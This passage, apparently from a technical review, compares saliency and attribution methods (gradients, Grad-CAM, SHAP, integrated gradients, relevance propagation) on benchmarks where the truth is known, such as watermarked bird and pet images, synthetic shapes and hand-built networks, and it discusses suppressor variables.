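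This objection does not undermine the weaker conclusion that attribution methods can reveal reliance on a background, but the evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Adebayo and colleagues used a second mask, which weights the background by its attribution in a picture without an animal. The maps from all 15 methods closely matched this mask, with similarities of 0.78 to 0.98. But any method whose map of the bamboo stays the same when a dog is added will score high with this mask, and an edge detector's map would stay the same too. VarGrad, which maps the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.98 with this mask and only 0.075 with the original one.

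Zhou and colleagues make the same objection to BAM's ten scene models, since a network could recognise a bamboo forest without using the dog. But Yang and Kim measured how much the networks relied on the dog, and found that removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points in six of the ten. Nine of the ten networks had trained on many images without a dog, though never on a bamboo forest without one, so the objection that the altered images were unfamiliar is only partly right here.

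The objection does not apply to BAM's object model, because this test does not require removing anything. The scene holds no information about the object, so the network's accuracy of 91 per cent shows that it uses the object. Zhou and colleagues found a way to create the same situation in any labelled dataset.

### Reassigning the labels

Their method first weakens the link between the original images and their labels. In a task with two classes, each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other one. A network that sees only the original content can then expect an accuracy of at most

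$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

The tester then adds a mark, such as a watermark, that depends on the new label. Any network whose expected accuracy exceeds $p^*$ must use the mark.

Suppose the test set has 100 common terns and 100 Forster's terns. With $r = 0.8$, about 20 birds of each species receive the wrong label, so a network that correctly identifies every bird matches about 160 of the 200 new labels. The tester puts a watermark on every image now labelled "common tern", so a network that detects watermarks can match all 200 labels.

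Some networks may beat $p^*$ by luck. A network with an expected accuracy of 80 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of getting at least 170 of the 200 right, but only about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting at least 190 right. An accuracy of 95 per cent is therefore overwhelming evidence that the network uses the watermark, but 85 per cent is not.

Even at 95 per cent, the network may also use the bird, because the species and the watermark indicate the same label in 80 per cent of the images. Setting $r = 0.5$ almost rules this out. The species then carries no information about the label, $p^*$ falls to 50 per cent, and using the bird would not improve the performance of a nearly perfect network.

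With more than two classes, $p^*$ is the largest entry in a table of the probabilities of changing each label into every other label. If ten classes are reassigned completely at random, $p^*$ is 10 per cent, the same limit that applies to BAM's object model without the object.

### When a missing mark is the evidence

Since a network can recognise a class by the absence of a mark, a correct map may highlight an empty corner. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by scoring the joint region, which contains every pixel that any of the possible marks could change. If $\phi_l(x)$ is the region that mark $l$ would change in image $x$, and $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, then

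$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x), \qquad \mathrm{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \phi_\cup} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

When $r = 0.5$ and the network is nearly perfect, almost all the attribution should fall inside this region.

Using the joint region keeps the test from rejecting some correct maps, but it also makes the test accept some wrong ones. If one class has its watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, a map that highlights only the bottom scores 100 per cent even when the network uses only the top.

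The approach also works poorly if the mark can appear anywhere. In BAM, the dog's position is random, so the joint region for the ten scene models would cover most of the image and nearly any map would score well. Pasting the dog in a fixed part of the image would solve this, but it would also make the task easier for the network.

*What is Missing?* (2026) suggests testing whether a network uses a feature's absence as evidence by looking at images where the feature is present. For example, if a network treats the lack of a watermark as evidence for a class, the watermark should have a negative score in that class's attribution map for a watermarked image from the other class. Standard practice explains a class only on its own images, so it misses most evidence of this kind. A negative score isn't proof, however, because attribution maps are noisy.

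### Artefacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues applied label reassignment to new photographs of bird species that a classifier had often confused. They used five marks that could enter a dataset by accident: a watermark, a stripe of noisy pixels, a stripe with shifted colours, a darkened centre and a blurred periphery. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from random starting weights, each on a random pair of similar species and a random type of mark. They set $r$ to 0.5 and marked only one class.

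Seventy per cent of the networks had a test accuracy above 95 per cent. Zhou and colleagues used these networks to compare five attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. LIME divides an image into segments, hides random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the network's resulting outputs. SHAP approximates Shapley values, here using gradients.

No method consistently put nearly all its attribution in the joint region. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would score 40 per cent. SHAP gave the region about 3.3 times as much attribution per pixel as the rest of the image, so its maps contained information about the mark. But almost a third of its attribution fell on pixels that couldn't help the network predict the label.

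Some of that third may still be correct. High accuracy limits how often the bird can change the network's answer, but not how much it can change the score. A white wing could raise the score for "common tern" in one image and lower it in another without changing either answer. Measuring the score with different birds behind the same mark would show how large this effect is.

Most of the methods also failed to show how networks came to rely on the mark during training. As a network's accuracy rises above 50 per cent, it must be using the mark more, so the marked region's share of attribution should grow. This trend was clear only for SHAP with watermarks, and was weak or noisy for the other combinations.

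The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network checks for a watermark and defaults to the other class if it finds none. A method that hides parts of the image can remove a watermark but can't easily create one, so it has trouble showing that a missing watermark mattered.

They also varied how visible the marks were while keeping the region the same, for example by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave more attribution to the region as the watermark became more visible, and the other combinations showed no consistent trend. This is a practical weakness in SHAP, because people need attribution maps most for artefacts they can't easily see.

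### How much credit the mark should get

When $r$ is above 0.5, a network can use both the bird and the mark, so there is no obvious correct share for either. Zhou and colleagues take a minimum share for the mark from the Shapley value. They treat the marked region $M$ and the original content $O$ as two players who together produce the network's accuracy. If $a(\cdot)$ is the accuracy with the given information, the mark's value is

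$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big].$$

For a perfect network, $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$ and $a(M) = a(M \cup O) = 1$, while $a(O)$ is at most $r$. The mark's value is therefore at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - r)$. The values of the two players sum to ½, so the mark's share of the total is at least

$$1.5 - r.$$

The minimum is 100 per cent at $r = 0.5$, 70 per cent at $r = 0.8$ and 50 per cent at $r = 1$.

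Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks with values of $r$ from 0.5 to 1, all with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Many of the methods violated the minimum, though the violations are plotted and not counted. With watermarks, SHAP's attribution clearly fell as $r$ rose, as expected, and the gradient stayed within the permitted range only on images that contained the watermark. With the other marks, these patterns disappeared, even for SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values.

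Violations near $r = 0.5$ are strong evidence against a method, but those near $r = 1$ are not. At $r = 1$, a network can ignore the watermark and classify every bird by its species. The watermark still gets full accuracy under the definition of $a(M)$, which depends on whether the network's answers are correct among images with the same mark, because all these images have the same label. The minimum then requires half the attribution to go to the watermark, even though the network never uses it. Zhou and colleagues call this consequence of the definition "somewhat counter-intuitive" but leave open whether it is reasonable.

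SHAP's pixel scores also differ from this two-player calculation because they explain the output for one image, whereas the minimum concerns accuracy over a dataset. Summing the scores' absolute values also prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling. SHAP could therefore approximate its own Shapley values well and still fall below the minimum.

### Rules that involve several objects

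*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces a benchmark called SMERF to test more complicated reasoning than reliance on a single artificial mark. Each image is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Any of these can be missing, which gives 12 combinations. Seven rules determine the labels. The last column shows which objects the benchmark counts as relevant in an image with a letter and the large box but no small box.

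| Rule for the label | Relevant objects |
|---|---|
| The large box decides | Large box |
| The letter decides | Letter |
| Positive only if both boxes are present | None |
| If the small box is present, the large box decides; otherwise the letter does | Letter |
| If the large box is present, the small box decides; otherwise the letter does | Large box |
| If the small box is present, the letter decides; otherwise the large box does | Large box |
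| If the large box is present, the letter decides; otherwise the small box does | Large box and letter |

For each rule, Kim and colleagues trained a network on every combination of objects the rule applies to, and checked that it was nearly perfect on new images of each combination. Some combinations differ by only one object, so the researchers could test directly which objects changed the network's answer. The training data also included images without the object, which avoids the usual problem that removing something produces images unlike those the network was trained on.

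They tested ten leading methods and counted a result as a success if more than half of the attribution fell on the relevant objects. With the two simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. One version of DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network, was the only method to succeed on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. With the five complex rules, average scores mostly fell below one half. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation was the only method to succeed on all such combinations for any of these rules, and it did so for just one.

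The integrated gradients maps highlighted practically every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have told from them which rule the network followed. The large box often looked the most important even when it was irrelevant. A map that just copied the picture would also highlight the large box more than the small one, because the large box has more white pixels.

The black background may explain part of the difference between methods. If black is encoded as 0, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black reference always leave the background blank, while the plain gradient does not necessarily do so. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score was far below one half, even with the simple rules.

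SMERF's definition of a correct attribution map is also questionable when an object is absent. Under the fifth rule in the table, the picture with the large box gets a negative label because the small box is missing. The small box could have been anywhere, so a correct map might spread some attribution across the empty background, but the benchmark counts only attribution on the large box as correct. All the methods failed on pictures of this kind, but they also failed when both boxes were present, where a missing object can't explain the failure.

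Cases where irrelevant objects receive more attribution than relevant ones are therefore better evidence of failure than low scores on the relevant objects. Such cases occurred in most combinations under the complex rules. Other architectures gave similar results, so the drop from simple to complex rules doesn't depend on one small network. However, a rule about boxes and letters is very different from how a classifier recognises a bird.

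### Networks with disconnected inputs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele's *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* controls which pixels can reach the output, rather than controlling the training data. Its DiFull test arranges four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid. A trained VGG11 or ResNet18 processes each photograph separately and gives it its own class scores. The other three photographs can't affect a given photograph's scores, so any attribution to them must be wrong.

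The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the connected photograph. A uniform map scores 25 per cent. To test whether a method only highlights things that look like the class, Rao and colleagues put another image of the same class in the opposite corner. A method that describes the network correctly should assign no attribution to this second image.

Guided backpropagation, the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all had nearly perfect scores. Grad-CAM highlighted both images of the class, although the gradients for the second image are zero. It applies each feature map's weight to the whole grid, and the second image activates the same feature maps as the first. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and takes an average of the masks weighted by the output, did poorly because pixels in different photographs often share a mask.

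The scores are nearly perfect because of the design. The output doesn't depend on the disconnected photographs, so its derivatives with respect to their pixels are zero. The gradient would pass even if its map of the connected photograph were pure noise. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't evaluate the attribution within that photograph.

They also tested ordinary networks that process the whole grid together. When the gradient methods traced the output back to the pixels, they put almost as much positive attribution outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM normally works, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. Part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage may therefore come from explaining only the end of the network, which is an easier task.

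Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull also matters less for ordinary classifiers. A ResNet averages over all positions, so a second image of the class would contribute to the score. DiFull rules this out by blocking connections that an ordinary network has.

### Networks with weights set by hand

DiFull shows which pixels a network can't use, but not which of the remaining pixels it does use. Controlling the training data can't fully show which pixels a network uses either. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* and assumes that a network uses the shapes, since the backgrounds don't predict the class. The network can't classify the images accurately from the background, but it could recognise a square from one corner, in which case a map that covers the whole square would be wrong.

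In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a network that reached 100 per cent training accuracy using only the objects at the edge of the image, although those in the centre were also meant to matter. The researchers therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand.

Their main network names the most common colour among several coloured patches on a uniform background. It detects a particular whole number $N$ with ReLUs:

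$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N(x)$ is 1 only when $x = N$. To recognise a colour with red, green and blue values $(R, G, B)$, the network combines three such detectors:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big).$$

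This is 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, so every coloured pixel matters equally. Pixels of the chosen colour count for the class, and pixels in the other patches count against it.

Zhang and colleagues scored each method's map against the known answer, combining precision and recall, with 0.5 as the pass mark. DeepSHAP, another approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but gave both positive and negative attributions to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. LIME passed or failed depending on how it divided the image into segments. Grad-CAM passed when the researchers considered only positive evidence and blurred the known answer to match its coarse maps.

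Integrated gradients passed when its reference was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when the reference was black. This small difference in colour can matter because one version of the network is built to behave unpredictably for colours outside its design, including black. In that version, changing the background from black to dark grey does change the output, so integrated gradients may be correctly attributing an effect that the test was not meant to measure.

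The unpredictable behaviour was meant to imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar images, and it confirms the main objection to removal tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by three removal tests and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answer. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Removal test | Without unpredictable behaviour | With unpredictable behaviour |
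|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three tests became less accurate, and the insertion test became almost useless. The size of the drop depends on how Zhang and colleagues designed the unpredictable behaviour, so it may be larger or smaller in trained networks.

Their colour detectors also respond more abruptly than trained networks usually do. Changing one colour channel by a single step out of 255 turns a detector off completely. If a method fails on one of these networks, that refutes the claim that it works on every network of that type, but it may still work well on the networks that people use.

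### Hand-built and trained networks compared

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how much this matters. The benchmark contains small hand-built networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour, such as an interaction between two features, and networks trained on the same tasks. In one task, switching on a second feature cancels the effect of the first. The table shows the mean squared error of the attributions, so lower is better.

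| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| LIME with linear regression | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Integrated gradients has about three times the error of Shapley value sampling on the hand-built network, but about the same error on the trained network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built network concentrates the cancellation in a few neurons, where ReLUs block the gradient, while a trained network spreads it over many. The hand-built network therefore exaggerates a real weakness of gradient methods. The comparison isn't exact, because the trained network makes prediction errors and may not follow the intended rule. Some of its attribution errors may be differences between the network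 and the rule.

Known answers are particularly useful for finding software errors. In another task, some features add the same amount to every class score and so can't affect the class probabilities. DeepLIFT should ignore them, but its implementation in Captum, a widely used software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities instead of the class scores. Correcting this step reduced the error to zero. On an ordinary network, it would have been hard to tell this bug from a weakness of the method.

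For images and text, Lee and colleagues return to trained networks. One convolutional network learnt to classify shapes on balanced backgrounds, and another learnt from data in which the background helped to predict the shape. Integrated gradients put 95 per cent of its attribution on the shape in the first network and 53 per cent in the second. The expected direction of this difference is the same as in BAM's comparison between models, but Lee and colleagues don't report separately testing how much the second network relied on the background.

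For text, they trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the most reliable version, deleting words one at a time assigned all the attribution to the trigger, while integrated gradients assigned it only 4 per cent. Deletion has an advantage in this test because removing the trigger stops the response.

### Measuring importance by removing parts

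Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, also use trained networks, but measure what each network relies on instead of trying to guarantee it. They build on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The importance of part $S_j$ in image $x$ is the change in the network's output when the part disappears:

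$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

The FunnyBirds training data include birds with missing parts, so such images are familiar to the network. The result of removing a part also shows what this particular network does, even if it has learnt the wrong rule.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to bird silhouettes, to time series that trace the outline of a silhouette, and to tables of numbers. They tested nine attribution methods, though not every method on every kind of data. One of their measures, similarity, is the overlap between the method's distribution of importance and the correct one, with 1 as a perfect score. No method did well throughout:

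| Data | Highest similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, 0.380 | LIME, 0.293 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.522 | KernelSHAP, 0.007 |
| Tables | Gradient, 0.980 | LIME, 0.560 |

The ranking of methods depends on the measure. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity but the highest score, 0.932, on a measure of how well a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME's segments separate the bird from the background, which raises its score on the second measure even when LIME marks the wrong part of the bird as important.

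Under this definition, alternative clues are still a problem. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, both may get an importance of zero.

The definition also explains why the gradient did well on tabular data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower each feature by one hundredth of its range, rather than removing it, and record the change in the output. This is almost the same as estimating the gradient numerically, so the gradient was bound to score well. If they had set each feature to zero instead, the correct answers would have been different, and the gradient might not have scored highest.

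## Separating what the model learnt from what stands out in the image

Even when a network relies on a watermark, that may not be why a saliency map highlights it. Watermarks are bright and have sharp edges, so a method that favours such features would highlight them for any network. In a well-known case from 2019, a relevance propagation map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues ask whether such a map would look any different if the network had not learnt to use the watermark.

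They make both of BAM's comparisons in one experiment. They compare differently trained networks on the same image, and one network on the same image with and without the watermark.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, under three conditions. In the informative condition, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top, made up of a logo and some text. In the balanced condition, half of the images in each class had the watermark, so it gave no information about the class. In the watermark-free condition, none did. They trained 25 networks per condition, one for each combination of five random divisions of the data and five random starts.

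The table shows each group's AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training condition | Tested on informative watermarks | Tested on balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Watermark-free | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the networks in the informative condition used the watermark. They also used the animal, since they still reached 0.86 without watermarks.

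These figures give a rough estimate of how much the watermark mattered. In the informative data, a watermark multiplies the odds of "dog" by four, and its absence divides them by four. Suppose a network recognises the animals alone with an AUROC of 0.86, has normally distributed scores, and adds exactly this evidence from the watermark. It would then reach 0.93 on the informative test images and 0.79 on the balanced ones, both very close to the measured values. In such a network, adding the watermark changes the score slightly more than replacing a typical cat with a typical dog. The reliance on the watermark was partial but large enough that a good attribution method should detect it.

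### Five explanations for a highlighted watermark

Clark and colleagues measure the relative importance of the watermarked area (RIW):

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p \in W} a_p}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{p} a_p}.$$

Here $a_p$ is the absolute attribution of pixel $p$, averaged over the colour channels, $W$ is the set of 1,983 watermark pixels, and $D$ is the set of all 16,384 pixels in the image. At an RIW of 1, the watermark's pixels get the same attribution as the average pixel. At 2, they get twice as much, so the watermark receives about a quarter of all attribution while covering about an eighth of the image.

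Five hypotheses about what drives attribution lead to different predictions:

| What drives attribution | Expected RIW |
|---|---|
| Information about the class | Much higher in the informative condition than in the other two |
| Suppression, where the network uses the watermark to correct the rest of the picture | Higher in the balanced than in the watermark-free condition |
| Novelty | High only when watermark-free networks see a watermark |
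| Salience | High for every watermarked image, whatever the training |
| Something else, or a mixture | None of these patterns alone |

The experiment covers five attribution methods: integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. GradientSHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients between a reference input and the image. Deconvolution is similar to guided backpropagation, but it lets a signal through even if the neuron was inactive on the forward pass. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation uses the small constant $\varepsilon$, and the other uses separate factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for positive and negative contributions. For comparison, Clark and colleagues also calculated the RIW of a simple edge filter's output and of the image's pixel values.

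These are the averages for watermarked test images:

| Method | Informative | Balanced | Watermark-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| Relevance propagation, $\varepsilon$ | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| Relevance propagation, $\alpha\beta$ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |
| Edge filter | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
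| Pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

For the same photographs without the watermark, every average lies between 0.97 and 1.24. The presence of a watermark explains 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the watermark was informative or balanced during training explains only 2 or 3 per cent. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience is the main driver.

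The high values in the watermark-free condition may not be errors. Watermarks lowered these networks' AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87, and to 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The unfamiliar watermark therefore affected the output, probably by pushing it towards "cat". The balanced networks are a better control because their AUROC hardly changed.

The figure of 2 or 3 per cent makes the methods look less sensitive to training than they were. Clark and colleagues calculated it from watermarked and clean images together, so the total variation includes the large difference between those two groups. For watermarked images alone, their published means and standard errors imply that the difference between the informative and balanced conditions accounts for roughly 9 to 19 per cent of the variation. All five methods gave the watermark more importance in the informative condition ($p < 10^{-16}$).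 However, these tests use one division of the data and average over its five networks, so the $p$-values don't show how much the difference would vary with new training runs.

A comparison between two networks could therefore detect reliance on the watermark, as BAM's comparisons did. But someone debugging a classifier usually has only one network. With integrated gradients, the watermark would get 1.85 times the average importance if the network had learnt to use it as a clue and 1.68 times if it had not, and nobody could tell from a single map which was the case. A high RIW also doesn't mean that the watermark outranks the animal, because the average includes all the background pixels.

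### Bright pixels and sharp edges

To find out why these methods highlight the watermark, Clark and colleagues retrained the networks with inverted colour encoding, in which 0 means white and 1 means black. The pictures looked the same, and the AUROC values barely changed. But the watermark now lowered the RIW instead of raising it for GradientSHAP and the $\varepsilon$ version of relevance propagation. The same happened for integrated gradients, except in the watermark-free condition, where there was no visible shift. Deconvolution and the $\alpha\beta$ version of relevance propagation still gave the watermark more importance.

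Much of this is explained by how the watermark changes pixel values, turning $x$ into $1 - w(1 - x)$, with $w$ between 0.2 and 0.4. At $w = 0.3$, a pixel of 0.4 becomes 0.82. Integrated gradients with a black reference multiplies the average slope by the pixel's distance from black, so if the slope stays the same, the score roughly doubles. In the inverted encoding, the same pixel goes from 0.6 to 0.18, and its score falls by 70 per cent.

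This is the same dependence on the zero point that Kindermans and colleagues exposed by shifting the input. For the methods that multiply by the input, "salience" therefore seems to consist largely of pixel values far from zero. This result does not count against the plain gradient, which doesn't multiply by the input.

The behaviour of the other two methods fits sensitivity to edges better, because inverting the colours leaves the absolute output of the edge filter unchanged. Clark and colleagues find that the maps of all five methods resemble the edge filter's, but they rely on visual comparison and on averages over the watermarked area. Two maps can have the same RIW and still differ everywhere outside that area. The abstract of *XAI-TRIS*, an earlier benchmark (Clark et al., 2024), reports a more direct comparison, in which popular methods were often no better than edge detectors or random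 maps at finding the informative features.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole photographs. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with hue, lightness and saturation as the three input channels. In the informative condition, they darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the balanced condition, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. All other photographs had the same medium distribution of lightness.

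The networks trained in the informative condition had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images, 0.64 on balanced ones and 0.87 on unaltered ones. Suppose a network gives every lightened picture a higher "vehicle" score than any unaltered one, gives every unaltered picture a higher score than any darkened one, and separates vehicles from animals within each group with an AUROC of 0.87. It would have an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images and 0.64 on balanced ones, the same as the measured values. In such a network, lightness outweighs everything else in the picture, so weak reliance on lightness is not a plausible explanation for the attribution methods' poor results here.

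In these networks, darkness was as decisive as brightness, so both should raise the attribution of the lightness channel. Only deconvolution showed this pattern, and only slightly. The other four methods gave the channel more attribution in bright pictures and less in dark ones under all three training conditions. The gap between bright and dark pictures was somewhat wider in the informative condition, especially for the $\alpha\beta$ version of relevance propagation. Because a dark picture is close to a reference of zero, a reference of medium lightness might have given better results, but the experiment did not include one.

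### Features that help without predicting the label

A watermark can be useful to a network even if it gives no information about the class. The photograph keeps only 20 to 40 per cent of its contrast under the watermark's strokes, and a network that detects the watermark can correct for this loss. The watermark would then be a suppressor variable, like the measurement of pure disturbance in the example from Gjølbye and colleagues.

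*Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to interpret a reading. Here are four equally common invented patients and a model whose score is blood pressure minus half the age minus 115. A positive score means "ill".

| Patient | Blood pressure | Age | Score | Contribution of blood pressure | Contribution of age |
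|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 120 | 30 | −10 | −20 | +10 |
| Young, ill | 140 | 30 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Old, healthy | 140 | 70 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Old, ill | 160 | 70 | +10 | +20 | −10 |

The model uses both age and blood pressure and is always right. Age alone does not help to predict illness, because half of the patients at each age are ill. Blood pressure alone gives the right answer at most 75 per cent of the time, because a reading of 140 is ambiguous.

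The last two columns measure contributions relative to the average patient, who is 50 and has a blood pressure of 140. For the young ill patient, the whole contribution is attributed to age. This describes the model correctly, because the model treats an average reading as a sign of disease when the patient is young. But a doctor could easily conclude that young people are more likely to have the disease, which is false.

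Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, therefore argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relation to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls this requirement the statistical association property. It means that age must get no importance for any of the four patients. Removal tests conflict with this requirement. Removing age lowers the model's accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent, so methods that highlight age score better on these tests.

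The distinction also matters when fixing a model. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that attribution methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders (features that share a hidden cause with the label). The informative watermark is a confounder, and networks that used it did badly once its link with the class was broken. The balanced networks had an AUROC of 0.89 on all three test sets, so forcing them to ignore the watermark would help little and might do harm.

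Others hold that an attribution should explain the model, whatever the feature's relation to the label. For Shapley values, *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the interventional version, which sets a feature to a value without changing what is assumed about the others. The table shows its contributions for the four patients. The conditional version measures how the expected output changes when we learn a feature's value. It gives age no credit at readings of 120 and 160, where blood pressure already determines the diagnosis, but half the credit at 140, so it doesn't fully satisfy the statistical requirement either.

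Each version has a drawback. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, defenders of the conditional version object that the interventional one evaluates the model on inputs that never occur, such as, in this example, a 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 120. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application, and uses credit risk and biological discovery as examples. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what affects the model's decision, while a biologist wants to know what is related to the disease.

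The statistical requirement is too strict as a general definition of importance. If a label is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four combinations are equally common, neither switch alone is related to the label, but together they determine it. Age is similar in the example, because it perfectly separates the ill from the healthy among patients with a reading of 140. The requirement suits questions about the data better than questions about what a model depends on, and BAM addresses the second kind.

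Suppression can't explain the main result of the watermark experiment, though. It would make RIW higher in the balanced condition than in the watermark-free condition, but RIW was lower with all five methods.

### Evidence on the missing methods

The watermark experiment did not include the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, which did best in BAM's comparisons between inputs. No direct replication or published reply seems to have appeared by December 2026. However, three other experiments give some indication of the results these methods, or a different way of averaging, would give.

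Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the plain gradient on X-rays and dog photographs with an added text tag. They considered a network reliant on the tag if adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes changed more than 85 per cent of its answers to the tag's class. They considered a network normal if this figure stayed below 10 per cent for every class and every artefact they tested. They then used the structural similarity index to compare each gradient map with a mask that marked only the tag.

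For X-rays of hands, the plain gradient's maps had an average similarity to the mask of 0.65 in reliant networks and 0.56 in normal ones. For knees, the averages were 0.51 and 0.42. For dogs, the average was higher in normal networks (0.76) than in reliant ones (0.71). SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation also scored well above zero in normal networks. The results suggest that salience affects the plain gradient. But the similarity index can also be high because a map and a mask are both mostly dark. Comparing the maps for untagged images with the same mask would show how much this contributes to the score.

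Adebayo and colleagues also found that when networks relied on a blurred background, which is much harder to notice than a tag, none of the methods revealed this reliably. A method that tends to highlight salient features can therefore miss a real shortcut as well as suggest a false one.

A small test in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives a more favourable result for the two missing methods, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. It uses two networks that distinguish cats from cars. In one network's training data, every car picture had a white square in the corner. On test images with the square, that network was 98 per cent accurate, and the brightest point of its attribution map lay inside the square in 96 per cent of images for the plain gradient and 100 per cent for Grad-CAM. For the network that had never seen the square, the brightest point lay inside it in 0 per cent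 of images for both methods.

So the square's brightness alone did not attract the peak of either map. However, the experiment used only one network of each kind, and none was trained with an uninformative square. Reliance on the square was also much stronger than reliance on the watermark in the earlier experiment, since accuracy fell to 63 per cent without the square. The book is a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, which is another reason to treat the result as preliminary.

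In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) used relevance propagation and found a clearer response to training than Clark and colleagues did. They trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark on varying shares of the zebras, and then tested every network on the same watermarked images. They ranked the watermark against parts of the animal, such as the eyes and mane, by average attribution. The watermark stood out once about 15 per cent of the training zebras had it, while accuracy on images with and without watermarks remained similar until the share passed 25 per cent. Every test image had the watermark, so its presence can't explain the change in rank.

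The experiments treat the signs of attribution scores differently. Hinns and Martens average the signed scores over each region and then take the absolute value, whereas Clark and colleagues take absolute values first. A network that uses a watermark as evidence for "zebra" might give each of the watermark's pixels a score of +1, while a network that merely corrects for the watermark might give half of them +1 and half −1. Averaging absolute values gives 1 for both networks, but averaging signed scores gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

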